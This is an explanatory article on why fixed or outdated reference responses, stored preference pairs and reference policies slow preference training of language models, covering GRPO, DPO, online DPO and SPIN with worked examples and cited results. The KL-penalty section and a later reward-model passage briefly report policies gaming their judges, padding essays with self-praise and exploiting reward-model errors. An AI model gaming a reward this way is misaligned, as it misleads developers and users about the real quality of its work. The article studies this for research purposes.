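# Why fixed or outdated reference responses stall reinforcement learning from preferences

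## How preference training works and which of its parts can go out of date

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between responses. A person or a second model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and an update then makes responses like it more likely. Developers rely on this method for work that has no answer key, such as essays, summaries and conversation, because picking the better of two texts is much easier than writing a good one. The comparisons can go out of date if one response in each pair, or the whole set of comparisons, stays fixed while the model improves. The model then learns less and less from them, and progress can stall.

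### From comparison to update

Suppose a model is learning to write short essays. It receives a prompt asking whether cities should close their centres to cars, and it samples a few essays in reply. In reinforcement learning this model is called the policy. It is a probability distribution over responses, and π(y|x) is the probability it assigns to response y after prompt x. A judge then compares the essays. The judge may be a person, a language model instructed to pick the better text, or a reward model, which is a network trained on earlier human choices to score responses. Finally, an update changes the policy's parameters so that essays like the winners become more probable, and the loop starts again.

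*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) set out this loop for summaries of Reddit posts: collect human comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and optimise the policy against the reward model. The summaries being compared came from the current policy, the initial policy, human writers and other sources, so the reward model was trained on material of quite different ages.

A preference pair is the record of one such comparison, with two responses and a mark showing which was preferred. The preferred response is only better than the other one, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, so both responses may be bad.

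The usual way to turn such verdicts into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a hidden score r and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a and b are two responses to the same prompt, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Adding ten points to the score of every response to the same prompt changes no prediction, so only the differences between scores matter. To fit a reward model, developers adjust its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) across the pairs.

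The update itself is a policy gradient. Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of the accompanying course, reduces it to one line, which for a whole response reads:

change in θ ∝ A × ∇ log π(y|x)

θ is the list of the policy's parameters. ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which to move them to make response y more probable. A, the advantage, is a number for how much better than expected the response turned out. A positive A raises the probability of the essay, a negative A lowers it, and an essay with A = 0 has no effect on the policy.

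Suppose now that the policy has sampled four essays, and that the judge compares each of them with one older essay kept for the purpose, the reference response. Let the reward R of an essay be its probability of beating that reference: 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced what is now a very common way to turn rewards into advantages, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO. It measures each response against the other samples for the same prompt:

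A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

R_i is the reward of response i, and mean(R) and std(R) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. For the four essays, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the group advantages are roughly +1.4, −1.4, +0.3 and −0.3. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and scores from a reward model instead of comparisons with a reference response, but the formula works with either. As Lambert notes, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all samples get the same result, and some later variants of GRPO omit this step.

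### The KL penalty and DPO

A policy that does nothing but chase reward will find texts that score well without being good. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, met this in creative writing: after GRPO training against a scoring reward model, more than a fifth of the average response consisted of needless explanation, typically justification or praise of the text itself. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, a cost for straying from an earlier version of the model. Training then aims to maximise

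average of r(x, y) − β × D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the judge's score for response y to prompt x, and π_ref is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the model from the start of reinforcement learning. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses that the policy samples. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the frozen copy makes improbable. β sets the price of that divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it: the policy stays near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and its responses keep their variety.

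The same paper showed that this penalised problem has an exact solution, and that the solution makes a separate reward model unnecessary. The best policy is π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for the reward gives β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so the common term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

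L = −average of log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

y_w is the preferred response in a pair, y_l is the other one, and the average runs over the dataset. Lowering L widens the margin by which the policy, compared with the frozen copy, favours the better essay. A pair has most influence while the policy still has it in the wrong order. The margin is also all that counts: Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, warns that the probability of the better essay can fall during DPO, provided that the probability of the worse one falls faster.

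DPO needs no sampling during training, which reduces the compute required. This also makes it the clearest example of training on offline data, meaning responses and preferences that someone collected beforehand and does not update.

### Five things that share two names

Papers use the words "reference" and "baseline" for several of these parts. Four of them can go out of date, each in a different way. The fifth, which cannot, is easy to confuse with the others.

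| Part | In the essay example | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Reference response | The older essay that each new essay has to beat | The reward R |
| Stored pairs | A file of essay pairs with the better one marked | y_w and y_l in the DPO loss |
| Reference policy | A frozen copy of the essay model | π_ref in the KL penalty and the DPO loss |
| Judge's training data | The comparisons from which the reward model learned to score essays | The score r |
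| Variance-reducing baseline | The mean reward of the four new essays | mean(R) in the group advantage |

A reference response goes out of date because it stays the same while the new essays get better. More of them beat it, until their rewards hardly differ. Replacing the reference changes the rewards immediately. Against a reference one Bradley-Terry point stronger, the same four essays would earn about 0.60, 0.14, 0.36 and 0.27.

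Stored preference pairs become less relevant as the policy changes. Suppose the pairs contrast essays that state a thesis with essays that wander. Once the policy always states a thesis, its main fault may be thin evidence, and perhaps no stored pair shows that fault. *DeepSeekMath* defines online sampling as sampling from the current policy during training, and offline sampling as sampling from the initial fine-tuned model. Online sampling in this sense is also called on-policy sampling, but Lambert observes that in work on preference data, "on-policy" often means only that the responses came from the same family of models. Data described as on-policy can therefore be many updates old.

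The reference policy, which does not grade responses, goes out of date as the trained policy moves away from it. With π_ref, the judge and β all fixed, the exact solution above is also an end point. Once the policy reaches it, the objective no longer favors any change, however much better the policy's essays could still become. A newer π_ref moves the end point. Lambert describes the reference policy as permanently frozen and distinguishes it from the "old policy" in the GRPO formulas, a snapshot only a few updates old that produced the current batch. But practice varies, and in the iterative form of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference policy to the current policy at the start of each round. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of fifteen successive versions of a chat model in production, describes a reference policy that is a moving average of the initial and intermediate checkpoints,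 so it follows the trained model at a delay. Some training on mathematics, where a program can check the answer, uses no reference policy.

The reward model can also go out of date. One that learned from clumsy essays may score polished ones inaccurately. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, warns that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" when the policy's outputs change, so Meta gathered new human preferences on the latest model before each round of tuning. How much this matters seems to depend on the task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) compared a reward model retrained as the policy improved with one that saw only the original model's texts. For summaries of Reddit posts, human labelers preferred the policy trained with the updated reward model 71% of the time. For continuing a text in a given style, the reward model that wasn't updated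 did about as well.

These parts often go out of date together, which is one reason for the confusion. The standard DPO recipe samples its pairs from the model that then serves as π_ref, so the pairs and the reference are the same age. But the parts can be updated separately. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a training run that updates the reference policy but keeps the original reward model, to separate their effects. Its comparison also shows that updating π_ref after each round weakens the KL penalty, so a gain after an update may come from the newer reference or simply from the weaker penalty.

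The variance-reducing baseline is separate from the reference response. Raw rewards are noisy because an easy prompt raises every essay's reward and a hard one lowers it. Subtracting a typical reward for the prompt removes that noise without changing what the policy learns on average. A baseline b that does not depend on the sampled response subtracts b times the average of ∇ log π(y|x) from the average update. That term is zero because the average equals the gradient of the sum of all response probabilities, which is always 1. In GRPO, the baseline is the group's mean reward, which includes the essay's own reward. This shrinks the average update by a constant factor but does not change its direction. The proof does not cover GRPO's separate step of dividing by the standard deviation. The group mean comes from the current batch, so it rises as the policy improves and is never out of date.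 Replacing the reference essay changes the gaps between rewards: with the stronger reference above, the gap between the two weakest essays shrinks from 0.20 to 0.13. A baseline shifts all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount, so a fresh one cannot make up for a stale reference response.

### Where the "offline" problem got its name

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia and colleagues at Alibaba trained a creative-writing model with a judge that compares two texts, so every new text needed a reference to be compared with. They first considered using the best response from an earlier round of sampling as the reference for the next. They dropped the idea because the policy would soon write better than the reference, and comparison with a weaker text could then hold back learning. They called this an "offline" data issue. Another reason was that their judge only compares pairs, so picking the best of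 a whole group would have required a second model to give absolute scores. Their method instead draws the reference at random from the policy's current samples.

They present all this as design reasoning, under a heading about intuition, and the paper contains no experiment comparing the discarded design with the chosen one. *Writing-RL* (2025) varied the quality of the reference texts and found that weak ones led to rapid saturation, where nearly every comparison has the same result. That supports the worry about weak references, but the experiment tested their quality, not their age. The word "offline" is also imprecise here, because the policy in the discarded design would still have learned from its own fresh samples, and only the responses they were compared with would have been old.

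### Four views and three questions

Researchers have responded to outdated comparisons in four ways. Some argue that training pairs should come from the current model, so that the comparisons cover the texts it now writes. Others keep the reference response but improve it along with the model. A third group disagrees with both and argues that a fixed dataset is enough if its pairs are well chosen. A fourth considers a fixed reference useful because it helps keep the policy from exploiting its judge.

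These views differ on three questions. The first is whether the age of the data matters apart from its content, so that even excellent stored essays lose value as the policy changes. The second is whether moving the reference policy restarts stalled training or only relaxes a constraint on the policy. The third is whether the judge can still rank responses as they improve, since fresh samples and stronger references help little if it can't.

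## Why comparison with a weaker fixed response stops teaching

According to all four views, a fixed reference response can provide less training signal as the policy's responses become better than it. How quickly the signal weakens depends on how the judge's verdict is converted into a reward.

### How a graded reward flattens

In the essay example, the reward was the probability that a new essay beats the old one. Let d be the new essay's lead in Bradley-Terry points:

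R = σ(d), with d = r(y) − r(y_ref)

Here y_ref is the reference response. The slope of this curve is the extra reward that a slight improvement in the essay would earn:

dR/dd = σ(d) × (1 − σ(d))

The slope is 0.25 when the two essays are level, 0.105 at a lead of two points, and 0.018 at a lead of four. At a four-point lead, the same small improvement has about a fourteenth of the effect it had when the essays were level.

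The four essays in the example had rewards of 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. Suppose training raises each essay's underlying score by four points. Their rewards become 0.995, 0.959, 0.988 and 0.982. The reward gap between the best and weakest essays shrinks from 0.50 to 0.036, even though the difference between their underlying scores is unchanged.

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, train with a reward of this kind. Their judge estimates the probability that a sampled answer beats a fixed "ground-truth anchor", and they average its estimates over both orders in which the two answers can be shown. They note that the advantage shrinks as the sigmoid saturates, and they consider this a benefit.

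### Win-or-lose rewards and silent groups

Many judges report only whether an essay beats the reference. The reward is then 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so an essay that wins by a wide margin gets the same reward as one that barely wins. If an essay sampled for a given prompt wins with probability p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99.

GRPO learns from groups, so what matters is how often a group contains both wins and losses. Eight essays all get the same verdict with probability p^8 + (1 − p)^8. In that case every reward equals the group mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt adds nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. They also prove an exact formula for the other groups. If k of G responses win, the GRPO update for the prompt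 is

s × (average of ∇ log π over the winners − average of ∇ log π over the losers), with s = √(k(G − k)) / G

The factor s is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. It is largest when wins and losses are equal in number, and zero when the verdicts are unanimous. If the developers leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the factor becomes s². Averaging over the possible values of k gives the expected size of the update. For groups of eight, and for the simplest policy in the paper, which has a single parameter that sets the chance of winning, the results are:

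| Win rate p | Reward variance | Silent groups | Average update without division (p = 0.5 is 100) | Average update with division (p = 0.5 is 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 43% | 36 | 45 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 66% | 19 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 92% | 4 | 6 |

These figures hold for a single prompt. Win rates differ between prompts, so across a whole dataset the same average win rate usually means more silent groups. If half the prompts have a win rate of 0.8 and the other half a win rate of 1, the average is 0.9, but 58% of the groups are silent, compared with 43% if every prompt had a win rate of 0.9.

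The same arithmetic applies to any reward with two values. Bay and Yearick applied it to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight attempts would provide no learning signal because every attempt would receive the same reward. Jia and colleagues had this problem while training the judge for *Writing-Zero*. They rewarded the judge for ranking stored pairs of texts correctly, and dropped every prompt on which its attempts were all right or all wrong. Late in training, they were dropping over 95% of the prompts. Finding enough usable ones took so much computation that they stopped before accuracy had clearly levelled off.

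Dropping groups whose verdicts all agree avoids the computation of updating on them but doesn't make groups with mixed verdicts more common. At a win rate of 0.99, a developer has to sample about thirteen groups, or roughly a hundred essays, to find one with mixed verdicts. Jia and colleagues use a stricter filter for the writing model itself. With groups of 16, it removes a prompt if 13 or more of the verdicts agree. Against a fixed reference that the policy beats 90% of the time, this filter would discard about 93% of prompts.

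Larger groups do help, but the group must be much larger when the win rate is high. According to Bay and Yearick, a prompt with a win rate of 0.5 needs 11 samples to reach 95% of the update that an unlimited group would give, and a prompt with a win rate of 0.95 needs 69.

Judging answers on a finer scale also helps. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. The judge either marked each criterion true or false or scored it from 0 to 10. Scores reduced the share of groups with identical rewards in seven of eight settings. They also led to better average test results in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge, although they were not consistently more accurate than the true-or-false marks. This judge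 did not compare answers with a reference response, and scores can still bunch at the top when the reference is very weak.

### What dividing by the standard deviation restores

GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges small differences, which nearly solves the problem when the reward is graded and the judge is perfectly consistent. After the four-point rise, the standard deviation of the four rewards is 0.014 instead of 0.18. Dividing by it gives advantages of about +1.05, −1.62, +0.50 and +0.07, against +1.4, −1.4, +0.3 and −0.3 before. The order is unchanged, and the update is back to roughly its old size.

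But the division also enlarges errors. Suppose the judge's estimate of a win probability varies by about 0.02 from one reading to the next. That hardly matters when the rewards have a spread of 0.18, but it obscures the real differences between them when the spread is 0.014. The extreme case is a group of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, so a gap of 0.001 has the same effect as a gap of 0.5.

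With win-or-lose rewards, dividing by the standard deviation has no effect on a group with all wins or all losses, because there is no difference to enlarge. It does enlarge the differences in the few mixed groups. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the advantages for this case as √(q/p) for a win and −√(p/q) for a loss, where p and q are now the shares of wins and losses in the group. With seven wins and one loss, each winning essay gets +0.38 and the losing essay gets −2.65, as much weight as the seven winners together. Without the division, the advantages would be +0.125 and −0.875, about a third as large, which agrees with the calculation in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

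At a win rate of 0.99, about 97% of the mixed groups of eight contain exactly one loss, so when the policy does learn from such a prompt, the update depends almost entirely on the verdict on one essay. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't give the policy a new goal. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO with this division still maximises an increasing function of the probability of success, which peaks at a win rate of 1 against the same old essay.

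### When the rare losses are mistakes

Judging errors make this dependence on rare losses a larger problem. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict in 5% of comparisons, whichever essay is better, and the policy writes the better essay 98% of the time. Out of 1,000 essays, 20 are worse than the reference, and the judge records 19 of them as losses. The other 980 are better, but the judge also records 49 of those as losses. So 49 of the 68 recorded losses, about 72%, are errors. At a true win rate of 0.5, the same judge would record 500 losses, and only 25 of them, 5%, would be errors. Half of the recorded losses are errors when the judge's error rate equals the true loss rate.

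Judging errors also make uninformative groups look informative. In this example, the recorded win rate is 0.932, so 57% of groups of eight are unanimous, compared with 85% under a perfect judge. A filter that discards unanimous groups would keep the groups that are split only because of judging errors. High reward variance therefore doesn't prove that the comparisons still contain useful information.

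The policy still improves on average, because random errors fall on good essays of every kind and their effects largely cancel over many groups. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse GRPO with a judge that sometimes accepts bad responses and sometimes rejects good ones. In their model, the direction of learning depends on J, the rate at which the judge accepts good responses minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. When J is above zero, errors slow the policy's average improvement but don't reverse it. When J is below zero, the policy gets worse. The judge in the example has J = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Rad and colleagues also added artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python code. As predicted, its accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero.

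Their analysis also shows that the slowdown is worst late in training. With a perfect judge, the remaining share of bad responses eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. If the judge sometimes rejects good responses, the share shrinks only as 1/t, so cutting it to a tenth requires t to grow tenfold rather than about threefold. A policy that nearly always beats its reference is already in this late phase.

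The constant error rate is a simplification, because a judge probably makes fewer mistakes when one essay is much better than the other. If its error rate fell to 1% at a true win rate of 0.98, about a third of the recorded losses would be errors instead of 72%. But mistakes are not always random. If the judge regularly marks down short essays, those errors all favor longer essays and do not cancel out.

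### When the age of the reference makes no difference

None of this follows from the mere fact that the reference is fixed. Suppose the judge gives each text a score of its own, and the reward is the plain difference between the two:

R = r(y) − r(y_ref)

For a given prompt, r(y_ref) is the same number in every reward. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which includes the same number, so the two cancel. In a policy gradient that doesn't subtract a group mean, r(y_ref) acts as a constant baseline and drops out of the average update, as explained earlier for variance-reducing baselines. The four essays would have the same advantages whether they led the reference by one point or by a hundred.

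So the stall requires a squashed or win-or-lose reward, a noisy judge, or both. Which one causes it depends on the algorithm. If the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation, squashing alone shrinks the update. In GRPO, which does, a squashed but graded reward does little harm until the judge's errors are as large as the gaps between rewards. A win-or-lose reward removes the training signal under either method. Noise alone could also cause the stall if a judge's estimate of the distance between two texts becomes less precise as that distance grows.

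Jia and colleagues used a pairwise judge whose verdict becomes a reward of +1 or −1, so they could not take the plain difference between two scores. Their worry about an outdated reference was therefore justified for their design, but it would not have applied to the scoring reward model they used as a baseline.

### References that are too strong

The same curve flattens in the other direction. If an essay is four points behind the reference, the slope is again 0.018. Wins are now the rare outcome, and at a win rate of 0.01, a group of eight again gives no learning signal 92% of the time. With a judge that errs 5% of the time and a true win rate of 0.02, about 72% of the recorded wins are errors, and the policy learns to imitate essays that were actually worse than the reference.

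When the reference is strong, any progress raises the win rate towards one half, where comparisons are most informative, so learning can speed up after a slow start. Progress against a weak reference moves the win rate further from one half, so learning slows as the model improves.

With a strong reference, the policy may never begin to win. In Rad and colleagues' model, a kind of response that the policy never produces can't become more likely, because no sample of it receives a reward. *Writing-RL* avoids this problem by including the initial policy's own response among the references for each prompt. The others come from stronger models, and against those alone the policy would have lost most of its early comparisons.

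Dividing by the standard deviation seems to be more useful on the hardest prompts. In a simulation of 6,000 prompts by Bay and Yearick, GRPO, which does this division, made progress on those prompts, while the version without it stalled. When only one of eight samples wins, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, and if the judge is right, that sample is the most useful one for training the policy.

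### The same fading in DPO

DPO has no reference response to beat, but its stored pairs lose influence in a similar way. Let m be the margin inside the DPO loss, with β included, so that the loss for one pair is −log σ(m). Differentiating it gives

gradient of the loss = −β × σ(−m) × [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

The weight σ(−m) scales the policy update from the pair. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so m is 0 and the weight is 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.018 at m = 4.

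A model can reach that margin on long texts with small changes to each token's probability. With β = 0.1, a common setting, m = 4 requires the log-probabilities of the two essays to move apart by 40. If each essay has 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model can do this by raising the probability of each token in the better essay by about 4% and lowering that of each token in the worse one by about as much.

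Unlike the slope of σ(d), which falls towards zero at both ends, this weight rises towards 1 for a pair that the policy ranks opposite to its label. This makes wrong labels more influential as training goes on. Suppose 5% of the pairs have the wrong essay marked as better, and the policy has learned the true preference with a margin of 4 on every pair. Each correctly labelled pair then has a weight of 0.018 and each mislabelled one a weight of 0.98, so the mislabelled pairs account for about 74% of the total weight. If the policy memorises the wrong labels instead, the weights of those pairs also shrink, but the policy has learned the mistakes.

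The margin grows as the policy fits the pair, which can happen without the policy writing better essays, so it doesn't measure a lead over a reference response. A pair can therefore lose its influence while the fault it illustrates is still common in the policy's own samples.

The weight also depends on the reference policy, because m compares the two models. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to answer questions about images, mentions vanishing gradients as one risk of keeping the reference policy fixed while training moves on to harder pairs.

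### General results on reward variance

The link between small differences in reward and slow learning does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model or on any particular judge. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general limit. For a prompt x, let V be the policy's expected reward and STD the standard deviation of the reward over its responses. Then

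‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 × L × γ × STD^(2/3)

L is the length of the output, and γ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The theorem assumes bounded rewards and a model that turns its outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do. It holds for any average reward, so the same limit applies whether the policy nearly always wins or nearly always loses. A similar bound applies to PPO, which most preference training used before GRPO.

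The bound limits how large the gradient can be, but the actual gradient may be much smaller. For a win-or-lose reward, as the win rate p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the bound falls by a factor of about three, while the variance p(1 − p) falls by a factor of 25.

The 2023 experiments used a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets and two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had almost no variation in reward even though the average reward was low. In two of those three, rewards changed more during reinforcement learning on prompts with more variation, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.46. Under supervised training on example answers, the correlations were only 0.05 and 0.16.

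To rule out the possibility that learning was slow only because good responses are hard to find by sampling, the same paper used classification tasks with so few possible outputs that the gradient could be computed exactly instead of estimated from samples. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on low-variance inputs, while supervised training quickly succeeded. The result was the same when those inputs started with a fairly high average reward, which is the closest match to a policy that has become better than its reference.

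On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, reinforcement learning reached a training reward of 0.10 with the default settings. Three obvious remedies lowered it: higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied outputs. Supervised training beforehand raised it to 0.54. A higher learning rate enlarges the contribution of every prompt, so prompts with little variation still contribute little relative to the rest. GRPO's division does change that balance, so the theorem does not directly limit its updates. These experiments also used no rewards learned from human feedback.

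*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the result from gradient size to learning time. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the initial reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. If that variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and extremely small steps, and the constant in the bound again depends on the network's sensitivity.

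One of their experiments comes close to isolating the effect of a squashed reward. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. They then made a copy of that reward which ranked all responses in the same order but separated their scores less, much as σ(d) does at a large lead. This copy had a variance of 0.11. The policy trained with it improved more slowly than policies trained with less accurate reward models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Across all the rewards tested, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one epoch (one pass through the prompts). With longer training, the less accurate reward models did relatively worse because the policy learned to exploit their errors. In preliminary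 tests, multiplying the rewards by a constant, which raises their variance, did not change the pattern.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward. Razin and colleagues also proved, for simplified policies with one adjustable number per response, that one policy can learn quickly from a reward while another learns extremely slowly from it, even if both start with the same expected true reward. When they trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between policies. It can also differ between early and late stages of training a single policy, because the policy's responses change.

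## The view that training pairs should come from the current model

If both responses in a pair come from the current policy, they improve together, whereas a fixed reference response stays the same. In the essay example, the best of the four essays would beat the weakest with probability 0.90 both before and after the four-point rise.

Fresh pairs also focus the judge's labels on the policy's current mistakes. If the policy has just sampled the losing response, that response contains a fault the policy has now. Training against a fault the policy never shows does little to change what it writes.

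*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two gaps between stored pairs and the policy. The first exists from the start if a different model wrote the stored texts, and the second grows as training changes the policy. Fine-tuning the policy on the stored texts before DPO narrows the first gap but does not stop the second from growing. To check that another model's texts differ from what a policy would write, Guo and colleagues measured the probability that GPT-2 Large, an early language model, assigned to responses from the newer PaLM 2-S. It was clearly lower than the probability GPT-2 Large assigned to its own responses, including the less preferred ones.

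### Online DPO and its cheaper forms

One step of online DPO goes as follows:

1. The current policy samples two responses to a prompt.
2. The judge picks the better one. Guo and colleagues use a language model that reads the pair in both orders, and they average its two estimates because such judges tend to favour one position.
3. The pair enters the ordinary DPO loss, with the initial model as the reference policy, and the policy's parameters change.
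4. The next step samples a new pair from the updated policy.

Changing the parameters also changes which texts the policy samples. Guo and colleagues leave this effect out of the gradient, so their update differs from offline DPO's only in where the pair comes from.

Sampling and judging responses at every step is slow, so iterative DPO works in large batches. Developers sample responses to many prompts at once, collect the labels, train on the whole batch, and then use the resulting policy to generate the next one. If the copy of the policy that generates responses receives new parameters every s updates, no training pair comes from a policy more than s − 1 updates old. Online DPO has s = 1, and offline DPO never updates the copy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses a method that takes even less compute. It generates one batch of pairs from the policy before training and mixes it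 with existing data, so the new pairs are current when training starts but become outdated as the policy changes.

### The 2024 experiment and what followed

Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, on Reddit summaries and on two sets of conversations that test helpfulness and harmlessness. The much larger PaLM 2-L judged the fresh pairs. Offline DPO used the human preferences stored in each dataset. Human raters then compared the best model from each method:

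| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better | Mean quality, online and offline (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% | 4.41 and 3.57 |

On the summaries, two other preference losses, IPO and SLiC, gave similar results, with online training preferred in 65% and 71% of comparisons respectively. The offline model's win rate against the initial model fell sharply around step 3,500, while the online model's kept rising. The online models wrote longer responses, but raters also preferred their responses to offline ones of similar length.

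The comparison changed the judge as well as the age of the pairs, and the choice of judge greatly affected the results. According to Gemini Pro, the automatic evaluator, online DPO won only 36% of summary comparisons with offline DPO when PaLM 2-XS supplied the labels, but 47% with PaLM 2-S and 82% with PaLM 2-L. Human raters gave the model trained on PaLM 2-XS labels a mean quality of 3.41, about the same as offline DPO's 3.46, so fresh pairs with a weak judge did no better than old pairs with human labels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) also warns that online training on a weaker model's preferences may give poor results unless the reward model is updated along with the policy.

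Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared offline and online training from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and with the same judges: one reward model for all chat runs and one answer checker for all mathematics runs. The offline pairs came from the initial policy. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, the win rate rose from 27% to 53% with offline DPO and to 83% with online DPO. On Math500, accuracy rose from 47% to 54% offline and to 59% online.

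Their results also weaken the case for renewing pairs at every step. Renewing them every 10 updates gave a win rate of 82% in chat, and renewing them every 100 gave 59% accuracy in mathematics, practically the same as fully online training. Chat training was unstable when pairs were renewed every 100 updates, but the policy went through all its chat prompts in only 32 updates. Some of these runs also renewed the reference policy along with the pairs, so the gains may not all come from fresher pairs.

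Online training can also use scores for individual responses instead of choices between two. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) kept the fresh samples but had the judge score each one. The judge's scores agreed with human preferences more often than its choices did, and the resulting models beat those trained with Guo and colleagues' method.

### Why each batch can make the next one more useful

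*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why fresh pairs can help so much. The target is the policy that solves the KL-penalised problem exactly, and a number C measures the sampling policy's coverage of that target. In every direction in which the target's responses vary, the sampling policy's responses have at least 1/C times as much variance. A large C means the sampling policy rarely produces responses that differ in the ways that matter.

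An initial policy that rarely writes good essays produces few informative pairs. But if the first batch is large enough, training on it moves the policy towards the target. The new policy writes good essays more often, so the next batch contains more pairs of good essays, and training on that batch moves the policy closer still. With batches of a fixed size, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

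To bring the policy's parameters within a distance ε of the target, the numbers of labelled pairs needed are, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors,

offline, in the worst case: C / ε²

online: the larger of R² / ε² and C × ln(R / ε)

R bounds the initial distance from the target, and C is now the worst coverage of any policy within that distance. For C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 1,000,000 pairs offline and about 39,000 online. The proof assumes a simplified policy, preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model and a judge that reports them faithfully. With a different judge, the policy would learn that judge's preferences instead.

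Fresh pairs don't move the target. They only help the policy reach it with fewer labels.

### SPIN: a fresh loser and a fixed winner

Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, regenerates only the losing response in each pair. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) start from a set of prompts, each with a good written response that stays fixed. In each round, the previous version of the model writes its own response to every prompt. The fixed response counts as the winner and the model's as the loser, so no judge compares them. The new version trains on these pairs with a loss of the same form as DPO's, and the previous version serves as the reference policy.

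Training must stop once the model's responses follow the same distribution as the fixed texts. The average margin between winners and losers is then zero for any update. Because the loss is convex, its average can't fall below log 2, which is its value when the model doesn't change. Each pair still has a weight of 0.5, whereas pairs in ordinary DPO lose weight as the model fits them, but the updates from different pairs cancel out.

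If the model can represent the exact solution, each round gives

new p(y|x) ∝ old p(y|x) × (p_data(y|x) / old p(y|x))^(1/λ)

where p_data is the distribution of the fixed texts and λ plays the part of β. Suppose 90% of the fixed essays state a thesis, and the model's essays do so 50% of the time. With λ = 2, that share rises to 75%, 84% and 87% in three rounds. The formula contains no measure of quality. If the model stated a thesis 95% of the time, SPIN would push it back down towards 90%, even if a thesis always improved the essay.

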